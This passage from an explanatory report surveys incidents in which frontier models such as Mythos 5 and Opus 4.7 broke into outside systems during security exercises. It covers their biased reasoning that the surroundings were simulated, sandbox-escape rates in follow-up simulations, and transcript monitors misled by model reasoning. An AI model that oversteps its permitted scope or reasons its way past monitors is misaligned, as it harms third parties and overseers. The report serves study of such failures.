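| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model realised that the system was real and stopped |
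| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to abandon a task it could not finish | The model used up its token allowance |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% of it as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

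In another experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points shortly before it did something harmful and added a message saying that it must not touch any system outside the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A short test that states a rule and immediately checks for obedience could therefore greatly overstate how reliably a model obeys over hours of work.

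Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In reruns, adding proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model contacted the company's system, while adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining contact was reading pages or data. Training Opus 4.7 only to recognise real systems would therefore not have addressed the cause.

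Anthropic's audits had not predicted any of this. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, so the wrong configuration doesn't fully explain what happened.

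Anthropic has since simulated similar situations. In a security exercise that the model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. In a second set of scenarios, a model could finish its work only by breaking out of its restricted environment. Mythos 5.1 never tried to, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, although Sonnet 4.6 had done slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the security exercise. The rates are probably too high, because the automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. The models that did harm had also correctly concluded that their surroundings were fake.

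Even so, frontier models are unreliable in rare situations. Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol are production models, so a model that matched any of them could still behave this way.

### A training choice behind Mythos 5

Part of the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 seems to come from post-training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Reinforcement learning for one version included a few tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. Some of these tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted this. Training for the other version had no such tasks and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much easier to work with, and Anthropic released it.

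Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider range of such tasks. It then tested for biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained with the extra tasks averaged 2.8.

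Both versions started from the same checkpoint, so this is fairly clean evidence that post-training can improve conduct in a situation the developer had not anticipated when it trained the original model. But the improvement was incomplete, and Anthropic measured it in simulations it built after learning what to look for. The tests available before release had shown only a small difference between the two original versions. A group choosing between two training methods could also underestimate the difference between them if it relied on similar tests.

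### What monitoring can miss

Once a model is in use, a low rate of recorded misconduct can mean that it behaves well or that its monitor is easily misled. Anthropic checked whether its existing monitors would have caught its incidents. One that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. When the monitor saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI's graders for dishonest conduct in replayed conversations also read the model's reasoning, so they could make similar errors.

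Developers can also look for signs of trouble in users' replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures this way, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. This should work well when users notice that something is wrong. But the farmer may not know the dose is dangerous, and a manager who wanted the email about the injury deleted would have no reason to complain.

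Most of the evidence also reaches the public through the developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Until companies keep comparable logs, nobody can rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because that number depends on how hard each one has looked, and a company that has reported none may not have searched. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while assembling transcripts for METR.

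An outside group that hosts its own model can monitor it, but with far fewer users the group would learn much more slowly. At 10,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen once every 100 days on average, and the group would still have to notice it.
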